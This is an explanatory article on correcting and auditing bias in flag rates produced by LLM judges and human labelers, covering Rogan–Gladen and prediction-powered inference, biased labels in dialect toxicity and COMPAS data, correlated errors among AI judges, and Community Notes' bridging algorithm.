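Here F is the flag rate, b the corrected base rate, p the false positive rate and s the sensitivity. The judge has read n items that have no human labels, and people have labeled m₀ items as permitted and m₁ as violations. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose the auditor labels a random sample of 1,000 of group A's posts, finding 900 permitted posts and 100 violations, and leaves the other 9,000 to the evaluator. The corrected base rate is then 10% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. About two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate. If an evaluator flags 60% of violations and 50% of permitted posts, the correction divides by the difference, 0.1, which makes every error in the numerator ten times as large.

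For small samples, Lee and colleagues add two imaginary judgments, one correct and one wrong, to each set of labels before calculating the interval. Without this adjustment, a judge that happened to make no mistakes on 20 items would count as perfect. They also suggest a pilot of about 10 labels of each kind to decide how to divide the rest. When few items are flagged, most of the remaining labels should usually go to permitted items.

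In simulations with 1,000 unlabeled and 200 labeled items, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The method also worked on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

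If people are already labeling a random sample, the auditor could ignore the evaluator and report the share of violations in that sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction is more precise than using the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. By their formula, if 10% of posts break the rule, an evaluator must correctly classify about 93% of violations and 93% of permitted posts for the correction to be more precise.

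### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), avoids estimating sensitivity and the false positive rate. It estimates the signed bias directly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out how it works when the labels are yes or no:

1. Draw a random sample of the group's posts and obtain reference labels for them.
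2. In that sample, subtract the share of real violations from the share that the evaluator flagged.
3. Subtract the result from the evaluator's flag rate on the remaining posts.

In scenario 2, a typical sample of 1,000 posts from group B contains 100 violations, and the evaluator flags 220 posts. It overcounts by 12 percentage points, so the estimated base rate is 22 − 12 = 10%. A typical sample of 1,000 posts from group A also contains 100 violations, but the evaluator flags 135 posts. It overcounts by 3.5 points, so the estimate is 13.5 − 3.5 = 10%.

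The evaluator's verdicts help correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose the sample from B contains 115 violations and the evaluator flags 231 posts. The base rate estimated from the human labels alone would be 11.5%. But the evaluator flagged 23.1% of the sample and only 22% of the other posts, which suggests that violations are overrepresented in the sample. PPI subtracts the evaluator's 11.6-point overcount in the sample from 22% to get 10.4%.

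PPI is unbiased however poor the evaluator is, because the random sample measures the overcount. A poor evaluator does add noise, though. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by adjusting how much weight the evaluator gets:

base rate = share of violations in the sample + λ × (flag rate elsewhere − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the evaluator's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely those verdicts track the reference labels. With 1,000 labels, it would be about 0.71 for group B in scenario 1 but only 0.36 in scenario 2, where false flags make the verdicts less informative.

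Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, provided the labeled items are a random subset of the population under study. They also showed that, with yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The variance formulas give these margins of error for the gap between A and B, with 1,000 labeled and 9,000 unlabeled posts in each group:

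| Method | Scenario 1 (true gap of 10 points) | Scenario 2 (no true gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.1 points | ±2.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | ±2.7 | ±3.6 |
| PPI | ±2.4 | ±2.8 |
| PPI++ | ±2.0 | ±2.1 |

In scenario 2, both the Rogan–Gladen correction and ordinary PPI do worse than the human labels alone. PPI++ is the most precise in both scenarios, but it improves only modestly on the human labels.

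### How many labels each group needs

An auditor could tell a 10-point gap from no gap with 200 labels per group rather than 1,000, since the PPI++ margin of error would be about 4.5 points in either scenario. Detecting smaller gaps takes many more labels. Measuring the gap to within 1 point would take roughly 3,500 to 4,000 labels per group, even with an unlimited supply of unlabeled posts.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, offers a formula for planning such studies. It starts from the number of human labels that would be enough without any AI ratings. Unlimited AI ratings can reduce that number at most to

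required human labels = original number × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and AI ratings. If a study would need 200 human labels and ρ² is 0.7, the floor is 60. With 2,000 AI ratings, the study needs 65.

For group B, ρ² is 0.67 in scenario 1 and 0.30 in scenario 2, so the evaluator could replace up to two thirds of B's human labels in scenario 1 but less than a third in scenario 2. An evaluator saves the least work for the group it judges least accurately, which is the group auditors most need to check. Kim found that assigning more human labels to the kinds of items an AI rates less accurately could cut the total number of human labels by up to 13%, compared with labeling every kind at the same rate. That result is for estimating a single overall average, so the saving may differ for comparisons between groups.

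*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to develop rules of thumb for small studies: an LLM judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen labels are enough to run the calculation but far too few to settle a dispute like the one over groups A and B.

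Flag rates need correcting even when the evaluator agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a small systematic bias is more likely to look statistically significant when the evaluator has little random error.

An audit that also compares the error rates themselves has to count permitted posts separately. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between false positive rates in the 20 to 30% range takes about 292 permitted items per group. About 20 per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 2.6% and 33.3%.

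### Borrowing error rates from another population

Labels are expensive, so auditors often want to reuse error rates from an earlier study, a vendor's report or another group. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the base rate changes, as long as sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same. A reused PPI correction becomes invalid in that case, because the overcount it subtracts depends on the base rate.

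Suppose an auditor has labels only for group A and uses them to correct B's flag rate. In scenario 1, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives B's true base rate of 20%, while PPI subtracts A's overcount of 3.5 points and gives 18.5%. In scenario 2, the two methods give the same estimates, but B's true base rate is 10%. Without labels for B, the auditor can't tell from the data which scenario is true.

Ameur and colleagues derive the exact error that borrowed rates cause in the Rogan–Gladen correction:

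error = [b × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) + (1 − b) × (own false positive rate − borrowed false positive rate)] / (borrowed sensitivity − borrowed false positive rate)

Here b is the group's true base rate. For group B in scenario 2, the sensitivities match and the false positive rates differ by 9.4 points, so the error is 0.9 × 9.4 / 0.85, or 10 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case in which correcting two models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison less accurate. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and an LLM judge marked their answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. After a Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates, it was 33 points behind, and even the end of the interval most favorable to Gemma put it 19 points behind. With a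 different judge, the corrected scores also wrongly put Gemma behind, by 21.8 points.

The shared correction failed because the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma. Its sensitivity minus its false positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The raw gap of 12.7 points already had the wrong sign, and dividing it by 0.38 enlarged it to about 33 points.

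Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false certainty but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the real lead, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true value.

The same work recommends checking whether sensitivity minus the false positive rate differs between groups before using the same error rates for all of them. That check would have given a clear warning about the biology questions. On mathematics questions, it showed no clear difference, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6) when the models were practically tied. Finding no clear difference may only mean that the check had too few labels to detect one.

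Error rates can also change while the same people are posting, because AI companies update their models, platforms reword their policies and users start posting about new subjects. Pinterest therefore keeps sending a random part of its daily sample to human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues draw those posts with the same sampling method as the main measurement, because errors may be more common in widely viewed posts than in a convenient test set.

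One possible remedy is to measure error rates separately for each kind of content, so that they still apply when the mix changes, but this takes many labels. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues with 48 kinds of records of AI agents' work, 600 labels adequately covered only kinds that made up 21% of the target population. Even with 4,800 labels, the corrected success rates were off by an average of 7.7 points. The average error was about 2 points when people instead labeled a random 12% of the target population itself and the estimate combined those labels with the judge's verdicts.

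## When the reference labels are biased or missing

The calculations so far have treated the reference labels as correct. But labels come from people or other AI models, who may misjudge the same posts as the evaluator. Suppose that in scenario 2 the people labeling group B's posts recognize all 1,000 violations but also mark as violations 1,000 of the roughly 1,300 permitted posts that the model wrongly flags. The auditor then counts 2,000 violations, of which the model flagged 1,900, and 8,000 permitted posts, of which it flagged about 300.

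| | Group A | Group B, true value | Group B, biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 14.4% | 3.75% |
| Precision | 67% | 41% | 86% |

The auditor will wrongly conclude that B breaks the rule twice as often as A and that the model is, if anything, more careful with B's permitted posts. Correcting the flag rate does not help, because the corrections use the same labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (22 − 3.75) / (95 − 3.75) = 20%, and prediction-powered inference also gives 20% after subtracting an overcount of 2 points from 22%. More labels of this kind would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

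The model looks good here because the labelers make the same mistakes. If they had wrongly condemned 1,000 of B's permitted posts at random, the model would have flagged only about 144 of them. The measured base rate would still be 20%, but the model's sensitivity would appear to be 52% and its false positive rate would stay at 14.4%. The auditor would then see that the model treats B's permitted posts differently.

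### Dialect and toxicity labels

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found this problem in two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that crowdworkers had labeled and developers had used to train toxicity detectors. They used each tweet's wording to estimate the probability that it was in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many but not all Black Americans use. In both collections, tweets that were probably in AAE had toxic labels more often. The estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

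Detectors trained on these labels learned the same pattern. One flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that crowdworkers had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English. These false positive rates are calculated as if the crowdworkers' labels were correct. If the crowdworkers had called some harmless AAE tweets offensive, the true rate for AAE was probably higher, since the detector would have flagged many of those too.

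*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained detectors on five labeled datasets and ran them on millions of unlabeled tweets. One detector flagged as offensive 17% of tweets by users who mostly wrote in African American English (AAE), compared with 6.5% of tweets by users of white-aligned English. Another, trained on labels by feminist and anti-racism activists, still marked AAE users' tweets as sexist about twice as often (2.3% against 1.2%).

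These are gaps in flag rates, so they could in principle reflect real differences. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged they could not rule this out without trustworthy labels for both abuse and race. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) went further and treated every tweet in a collection of AAE as non-toxic, because its authors knew of no dataset labeled for both toxicity and dialect. Under that assumption every flag is an error, as in the tests of AI-text detectors on human essays, but nobody had checked that these tweets were non-toxic.

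An experiment on the labelers gave more direct evidence. Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, another was also told each tweet's likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could be offensive to anyone, workers who saw only the tweets answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those told the dialect and 30.1% for those encouraged to consider race.

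The tweets were the same in every condition, so their content cannot explain the drop. It is less clear which ratings were right. Sap and colleagues note that some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. When workers rated whether a tweet offended them personally, only the prompt about race made a significant difference.

Later, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how labelers' beliefs related to their ratings. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and another 173 rated about 600. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to rate posts in African American English (AAE) as more toxic and anti-Black posts as less toxic. In the larger group, the correlation between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts was −0.51. Changing the labelers can therefore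 raise the measured base rate of toxicity for one kind of post while lowering it for another. Some projects respond by recruiting politically balanced panels.

A post's topic may also contribute to racial disparities in abuse labels. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) found that certain topics were both strongly associated with race and more often labeled abusive.

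Replacing the crowdworkers with LLMs does not remove the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, 18 of 19 models rated the same content as more toxic in AAE than in standard English. The average difference was 9 percentage points. Comparing an LLM's labels with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal such effects, according to the study. A large set will not reveal these effects either if the human labelers have the same tendency.

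Adding labelers helps only with errors that they do not share. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula for the expected squared error of an average of k ratings:

expected squared error = bias² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V / k

Here the bias is the average error common to all the labelers, V is the variance of each labeler's remaining error, and ρ is the correlation between two labelers' remaining errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Suppose people rate toxicity from 0 to 1 and rate posts in some dialect 0.1 too high on average, with V = 0.04 and ρ = 0.2. The expected squared error is 0.050 with one labeler, 0.021 with ten, and 0.018 with unlimited labelers.

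Subjective questions may have no single correct label, so Mehrotra and colleagues estimate a separate average for each group of raters. When GPT-5.2 rated offensiveness without examples or human labels, its intervals contained the average human rating only 12% of the time across age groups. Prediction-powered inference with some human labels raised this to 95%. An auditor could likewise report the gap between A and B separately for each group of raters, but this would not settle whose ratings should define the rule.

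### How much label bias would change the conclusion

An auditor who distrusts the labels but has no better ones can calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a finding. This is called *sensitivity analysis* (not to be confused with an evaluator's sensitivity).

If A's labels are sound in the biased audit of scenario 2, but x of the B posts that both the labelers and the model condemned were really permitted, the model's false positive rate for B would be (300 + x) / (8,000 + x). This equals A's rate of 5% when x is about 105. So if only about 5% of the 2,000 condemned posts were mislabeled in this way, the model's false positive rate would no longer be lower for B than for A. But 1,000 of the condemned posts, or half, would have to be permitted for B's base rate to fall to A's.

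The dialect experiment gives a rough idea of how many labels could plausibly be wrong. Telling workers the likely dialect cut their "yes" answers about AAE tweets by 22%. If 22% of the condemnations in B were wrong and the model had flagged all of those posts, its false positive rate for B would be 8.8% and B's base rate 15.6%. The finding about the model would reverse, but B would still appear to break the rule more often. The 22% comes from other posts and a differently worded question, so an auditor should try a range of values.

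In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova developed this kind of analysis for criminal justice, where arrest is an imperfect label for reoffending. They examine how the results would change if some people who reoffended were never caught. Their main analysis assumes that nobody has a false arrest on record and that only white defendants have hidden offenses. They call these assumptions implausible simplifications and relax the second in a supplement.

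Suppose that Black and white defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data really reoffended at the same rate, despite re-arrest rates of 51% and 39%. About 295 white defendants must then have reoffended without being caught. Nobody knows their scores, but the extreme cases are that all of them scored above 4 or that none did. Applying the bounds of Fogliato and colleagues to ProPublica's counts gives these ranges:

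| | Black defendants | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, with 295 hidden reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% | 40% to 63% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

Under these assumptions, both gaps in COMPAS's error rates would remain even if the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Some readers of the dispute had attributed those gaps to unequal reoffending. Northpointe's defense, that precision was similar for the two groups, is much less secure, because precision for white defendants could be as high as 94%.

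Findings about calibration can be even more fragile. COMPAS passed a standard statistical test of calibration across races, but Fogliato and colleagues calculated that it would have failed if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being caught. If the hidden reoffenders were spread more evenly, it would still take only 30.

Label bias could also account for apparent unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk of reoffending. The apparent overestimate would disappear if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) derives and extends these results using causal models.

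The ranges are wide because the method assumes nothing about which labels are wrong. They would often be even wider in content moderation, since labelers can flag permitted posts as well as miss violations. Narrowing the ranges requires evidence about the labelers, such as the experiment on dialect.

### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Epidemiologists often have to evaluate a medical test when no perfect test exists. *Latent-class models* let them infer each person's hidden status from the results of several imperfect tests. In content moderation, the hidden status is whether a post breaks the rule, and the tests are the evaluators, which can be AI models, people or panels.

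The standard models assume *conditional independence*: among posts that break the rule, knowing one evaluator's verdict doesn't help predict another's, and the same is true among permitted posts. Evaluators can still agree often because they respond to the same violations, but they must not tend to make mistakes on the same posts.

Two evaluators can produce four combinations of verdicts on a post: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent figures. There are five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each evaluator. Three evaluators produce eight combinations, which provide seven independent figures for seven unknowns.

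| Design | Independent figures | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, one group | 1 | 3 |
| Two evaluators, one group | 3 | 5 |
| Two evaluators, two groups, separate error rates | 6 | 10 |
| Two evaluators, two groups, shared error rates | 6 | 6 |
| Three evaluators, one group | 7 | 7 |

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without reference labels if researchers apply them in two populations with different base rates. Each test must have the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both populations. That assumption is reasonable for some blood tests, but the purpose of a bias audit is to check whether the evaluator's error rates differ between groups, so auditors can't assume they are the same.

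The method can then give a wrong answer that fits the data perfectly. Suppose that in scenario 2 the human labelers judge all of A's posts correctly and recognize every violation in B, but also wrongly label as violations 900 of B's posts that the model flags and 100 that it passes. The combined counts for both groups would match those in scenario 1 with perfect labelers. Hui and Walter's method would give base rates of 10% and 20% and show no bias by either evaluator.

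With three evaluators, an auditor can analyze each group separately and no longer needs to assume equal error rates. Ameur and colleagues show how this works for AI judges. Count each flag as 1 and each pass as 0, and subtract the evaluator's flag rate for the group. Multiplying the results for two evaluators and averaging over all posts gives their covariance, c. Doing the same with all three evaluators gives a quantity T. Their equations imply that

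T² / (c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = (1 − 2b)² / [b(1 − b)]

where b is the group's base rate. The evaluators' error rates cancel out. A ratio of 7.1 corresponds to a base rate of 10%, and a ratio of 2.25 to one of 20%. (The complementary rates, 90% and 80%, give the same ratios, but T would then be negative if the evaluators do better than chance.) With three conditionally independent evaluators, the ratio would be 7.1 for both groups in scenario 2. In scenario 1 it would be 7.1 for A and 2.25 for B. The auditor could tell the scenarios apart without a single trusted label.

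This result depends entirely on conditional independence. Suppose B has 1,000 real violations and 1,000 permitted posts that look just like violations to all three models. Each model flags any of these 2,000 posts with 95% probability and any of the other 8,000 with 3.75%. The calculation gives a base rate of 20%, a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 3.75%, the same figures as the biased audit at the start. The 20% is the correct share of posts that the models tend to flag, but half of those posts do not break the rule.

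In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent. Estimates that used human labels for a random 10% of items stayed within 1 point. An auditor can instead allow for some dependence and report a range of base rates, but cannot tell from the verdicts alone how much dependence to allow for. Ameur and colleagues recommend human audits where the budget allows, with the panel of judges as a secondary check.

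### Shared mistakes among AI models

AI models could easily violate conditional independence, because companies train them on overlapping text and adjust them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Errors were substantially correlated, especially among more accurate models.

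Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven model families. In the main test, each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the reference. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

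effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Nine judges (k = 9) with a correlation of ρ = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent judges. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models were unanimous on 319 items and were right on 91% of them.

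Item difficulty explains only a small part of this correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Dawid–Skene, a common latent-class method for combining labels from different labelers, barely improved on majority voting.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found stronger dependence among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two chatbot responses in 91 to 93% of cases. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the leading models tested, those from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company.

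The cause is still uncertain. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible explanation by fine-tuning three smaller models on preference data, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly instead of rising. Leading models and small open-weight models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07), so mixing the two kinds provides more independent evidence than adding another leading model. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok.

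Models can disagree often and still share many mistakes. *Benchmark Illusion* found that top models gave different answers to 16 to 38% of the questions on a reasoning test, but two models that were each right 70% of the time would disagree on at least 42% of questions if their errors were independent.

In the same work, eight LLMs also rescored student essays from a trial of a literacy program. The program's estimated effect was 0.44 using the human graders' scores, but only 0.19 to 0.35 using the LLMs' scores, depending on the model.

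Average correlations like these come from tasks that have little to do with groups A and B, but the errors that matter in a bias audit are those on one group's posts. On dialect, 18 of 19 models from nine organizations leaned in the same direction, so an auditor who picked three of them would have little reason to treat their errors on AAE posts as independent.

### Differential item functioning

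Even without trusted labels, an auditor can measure how evaluators differ from one another. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLMs graded 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, although all 12 correlated similarly with human scores. This gap was the same whether Sunkavalli measured it from the human scores or from the models' own average, so the human scores mattered only for deciding which models were too harsh.

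Test designers use a similar relative comparison to look for questions that are unfair to a group. A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Nobody can observe ability directly, so analysts usually match people on their total score. In the widely used Mantel–Haenszel procedure, the analyst compares the two groups' odds of answering the question correctly within each band of total scores, then combines the results across bands.

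An auditor can apply this to an AI model that grades essays on five criteria. Suppose the model unfairly deducts one point for tone from each group B essay and scores the other four criteria fairly. A group B essay with the same total as a group A essay then deserves one point more. If that extra quality is spread evenly over the five criteria, the group B essay will score 0.2 points higher on each of the four fair criteria and 0.8 points lower on tone, so the comparison correctly identifies tone as the biased criterion.

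Now suppose the model takes a point from B's essays on all five criteria. A B essay with the same total as an A essay should have scored five points higher, one on each criterion. The deductions cancel this difference, so the matched essays have the same score on every criterion. The auditor finds no DIF, although the bias is five times as large.

If the model deducts a point from B essays on every criterion except spelling, matched B essays will score 0.8 points higher on spelling and 0.2 points lower on everything else, so the one fair criterion will look biased in B's favor. Analysts often remove a suspicious item from the total and match again, but removing spelling would widen B's apparent advantage on it to a full point and make the four biased criteria look fair. Matching on spelling alone would reveal the deductions, but the auditor would need evidence from outside the scores that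 spelling was the fair criterion.

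## Ratings by politically balanced panels and cross-party agreement

In research on political misinformation, the reference labels usually come from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. If these people lean left, their labels could make Republicans appear to share more falsehoods than they do. Some researchers therefore use labels from people whom the side flagged more often has reason to accept as judges, such as its own members, or from a system that marks a post as misleading only when people with opposing views agree.

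Suppose a panel of group B's members labels both groups' posts and favors its own side. It overlooks 30% of B's violations and wrongly labels 200 of A's permitted posts as violations, but otherwise judges correctly. In scenario 1, where B really breaks the rule twice as often as A, the panel finds violations in 14% of B's posts and 12% of A's. In scenario 2, where the base rates are equal, it finds violations in 7% of B's posts and 12% of A's. The panel finds a higher rate for B only in scenario 1, where the real difference is large enough to outweigh its favoritism.

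This follows from the earlier result that a measured gap is the true gap plus the difference between the evaluator's biases for the two groups. If the panel favors B or is neutral, the measured gap cannot overstate how much more B breaks the rule. But finding no gap would be weak evidence that the groups break the rule equally often. If the panel overlooked half of B's violations in scenario 1, B would appear to break the rule less often than A. The method also fails if B's members are harsher on their own group than on others.

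### News sites rated by both parties

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarizes a study that used this strategy on Twitter (now X). Mosleh and four colleagues began with 100,000 people who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

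The team compared the news sites that each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Politically balanced panels of laypeople rated the same sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

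Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* adds that the lay raters were 970 Republicans and Democrats, and that the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when only the Republicans' ratings counted. The lay raters gave relatively high scores to both the *New York Post* and *The New York Times*, and some of the lowest to sites such as Before It's News, so they were not simply marking down conservative outlets.

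The Republican-only ratings are the closest real counterpart to a panel drawn from group B, and they make it hard to attribute the difference in sharing to bias among liberal raters. The team found similar associations between conservatism and low-quality sharing in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which include data from 16 countries.

Twitter may have suspended many of these accounts for something other than misinformation, and it could have held Trump supporters to a stricter standard even if they also shared more low-quality news. Mosleh and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out bias by the platform, and argue only that unequal suspensions are not by themselves evidence of bias. They also caution that people who post about politics do not represent their parties, and that conservatives may have shared more misinformation because they saw more of it.

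The quality of a site is a rough substitute for the accuracy of a claim, because both trustworthy and untrustworthy sites can publish true and false stories. Laypeople may also distrust a site because they have never heard of it, which would count against a group that prefers obscure sites.

The choice of items to rate can matter as much as the choice of raters. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (Clemm von Hohenberg, 2023) reanalyzed an experiment with 24 headlines in which Clinton supporters had been better than Trump supporters at telling true headlines from false ones. When Clemm von Hohenberg repeated the analysis with random sets of 16 of the headlines, Democrats had a significant advantage in only 49.2% of the sets. Clemm von Hohenberg proposes defining the whole population of news in question and sampling from it at random. The 60 sites in the Twitter study were the largest in their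 categories, so the study provides little evidence about smaller ones.

### How the bridging algorithm works

A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), avoids the problem of site quality by using judgments of individual posts from Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking program. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X uses a *bridging algorithm* to display a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

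Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, explain the formula. The algorithm converts each rating to a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful) and looks for the values that best predict these numbers:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (note's viewpoint × rater's viewpoint)

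Suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 right-leaning raters have one of −1, and set the baseline and leniency to zero. Everyone on the left rates a certain note as helpful and everyone on the right rates it as unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.8, but the formula fits these ratings with a general helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.5. The prediction is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Another note gets an average of 0.7 from each side, so its general helpfulness is 0.7 and its viewpoint is zero. The algorithm ranks the second note higher, although the first has more supporters. (The real algorithm also penalizes extreme values, so its estimates would differ somewhat.)

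The algorithm estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone, without data on party support, but in the United States these estimates closely match party lines. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the viewpoint scale, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members on the other.

### The argument against rater bias

Renault and colleagues collected 218,382 English-language notes that volunteers had proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They used two methods to infer the politics of each post's author from the accounts the author followed. When the methods disagreed or one produced no result, they used an AI model to infer the author's politics from the author's tweets.

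| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that became helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. About half of this difference arose because people proposed more notes on Republicans' posts (1.5 times as many), and half because a larger share of those notes became helpful (also about 1.5 times as large). Renault and colleagues adjusted for the topic and for the poster's verified status, follower count and number of tweets, and found that the odds of a note becoming helpful were 63% higher if the poster was a Republican.

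Republicans' posts could instead attract more proposed notes because Democrats outnumber Republicans among the volunteers and target their opponents. But notes written out of partisan hostility should rarely win support from both sides, so a surplus of them would lower the success rate of notes on those posts.

Republicans' posts received 60% of proposed notes and 70% of helpful ones. If the roughly 44,000 extra proposals on their posts had all been unfounded, requiring agreement should have shrunk the imbalance between the parties. For example, if each party's posts had deserved 5,911 helpful notes, only 4.5% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts would have become helpful, instead of 10.41%.

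Other research also gives little sign that the raters favor the left. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) found that citing a left-leaning source lowered a note's perceived helpfulness by 3.8%, compared with 1.5% for a right-leaning source. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes by left-leaning and right-leaning writers in the United States had almost equal success rates (15.0% and 15.4%), which suggests that left-leaning volunteers don't write better notes.

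The argument convincingly rules out a simple partisan majority as the explanation, because the algorithm is designed to discount such majorities. But raters on both sides could still share a bias. The volunteers choose to join, and X publishes nothing about their politics. If the Republicans who join are unusually critical of their own party, notes on Republicans' posts will get cross-party support more easily.

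### Agreement is not truth

A post can be misleading even when the two political sides don't agree that it is. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe Community Notes as relying on "consensus rather than factuality". They found that only 12% of notes calling a post misleading reached "helpful" status, while 85% never received enough ratings from diverse contributors to reach any verdict. In the United States, 39.0% of notes about scams and fraud reached "helpful" status, but only 6.0% of notes about presidential candidates and parties did.

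A low success rate for proposed notes is hard to interpret, because many of the notes may have been unfounded or the raters may have been unable to agree about sound ones. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and 13 were rated helpful. Renault and colleagues use this example to show that a proposed note does not prove a post misleading. But divisive accounts on both sides have few helpful notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that helpful notes appeared on 3% of Elon Musk's annotated posts and less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign.

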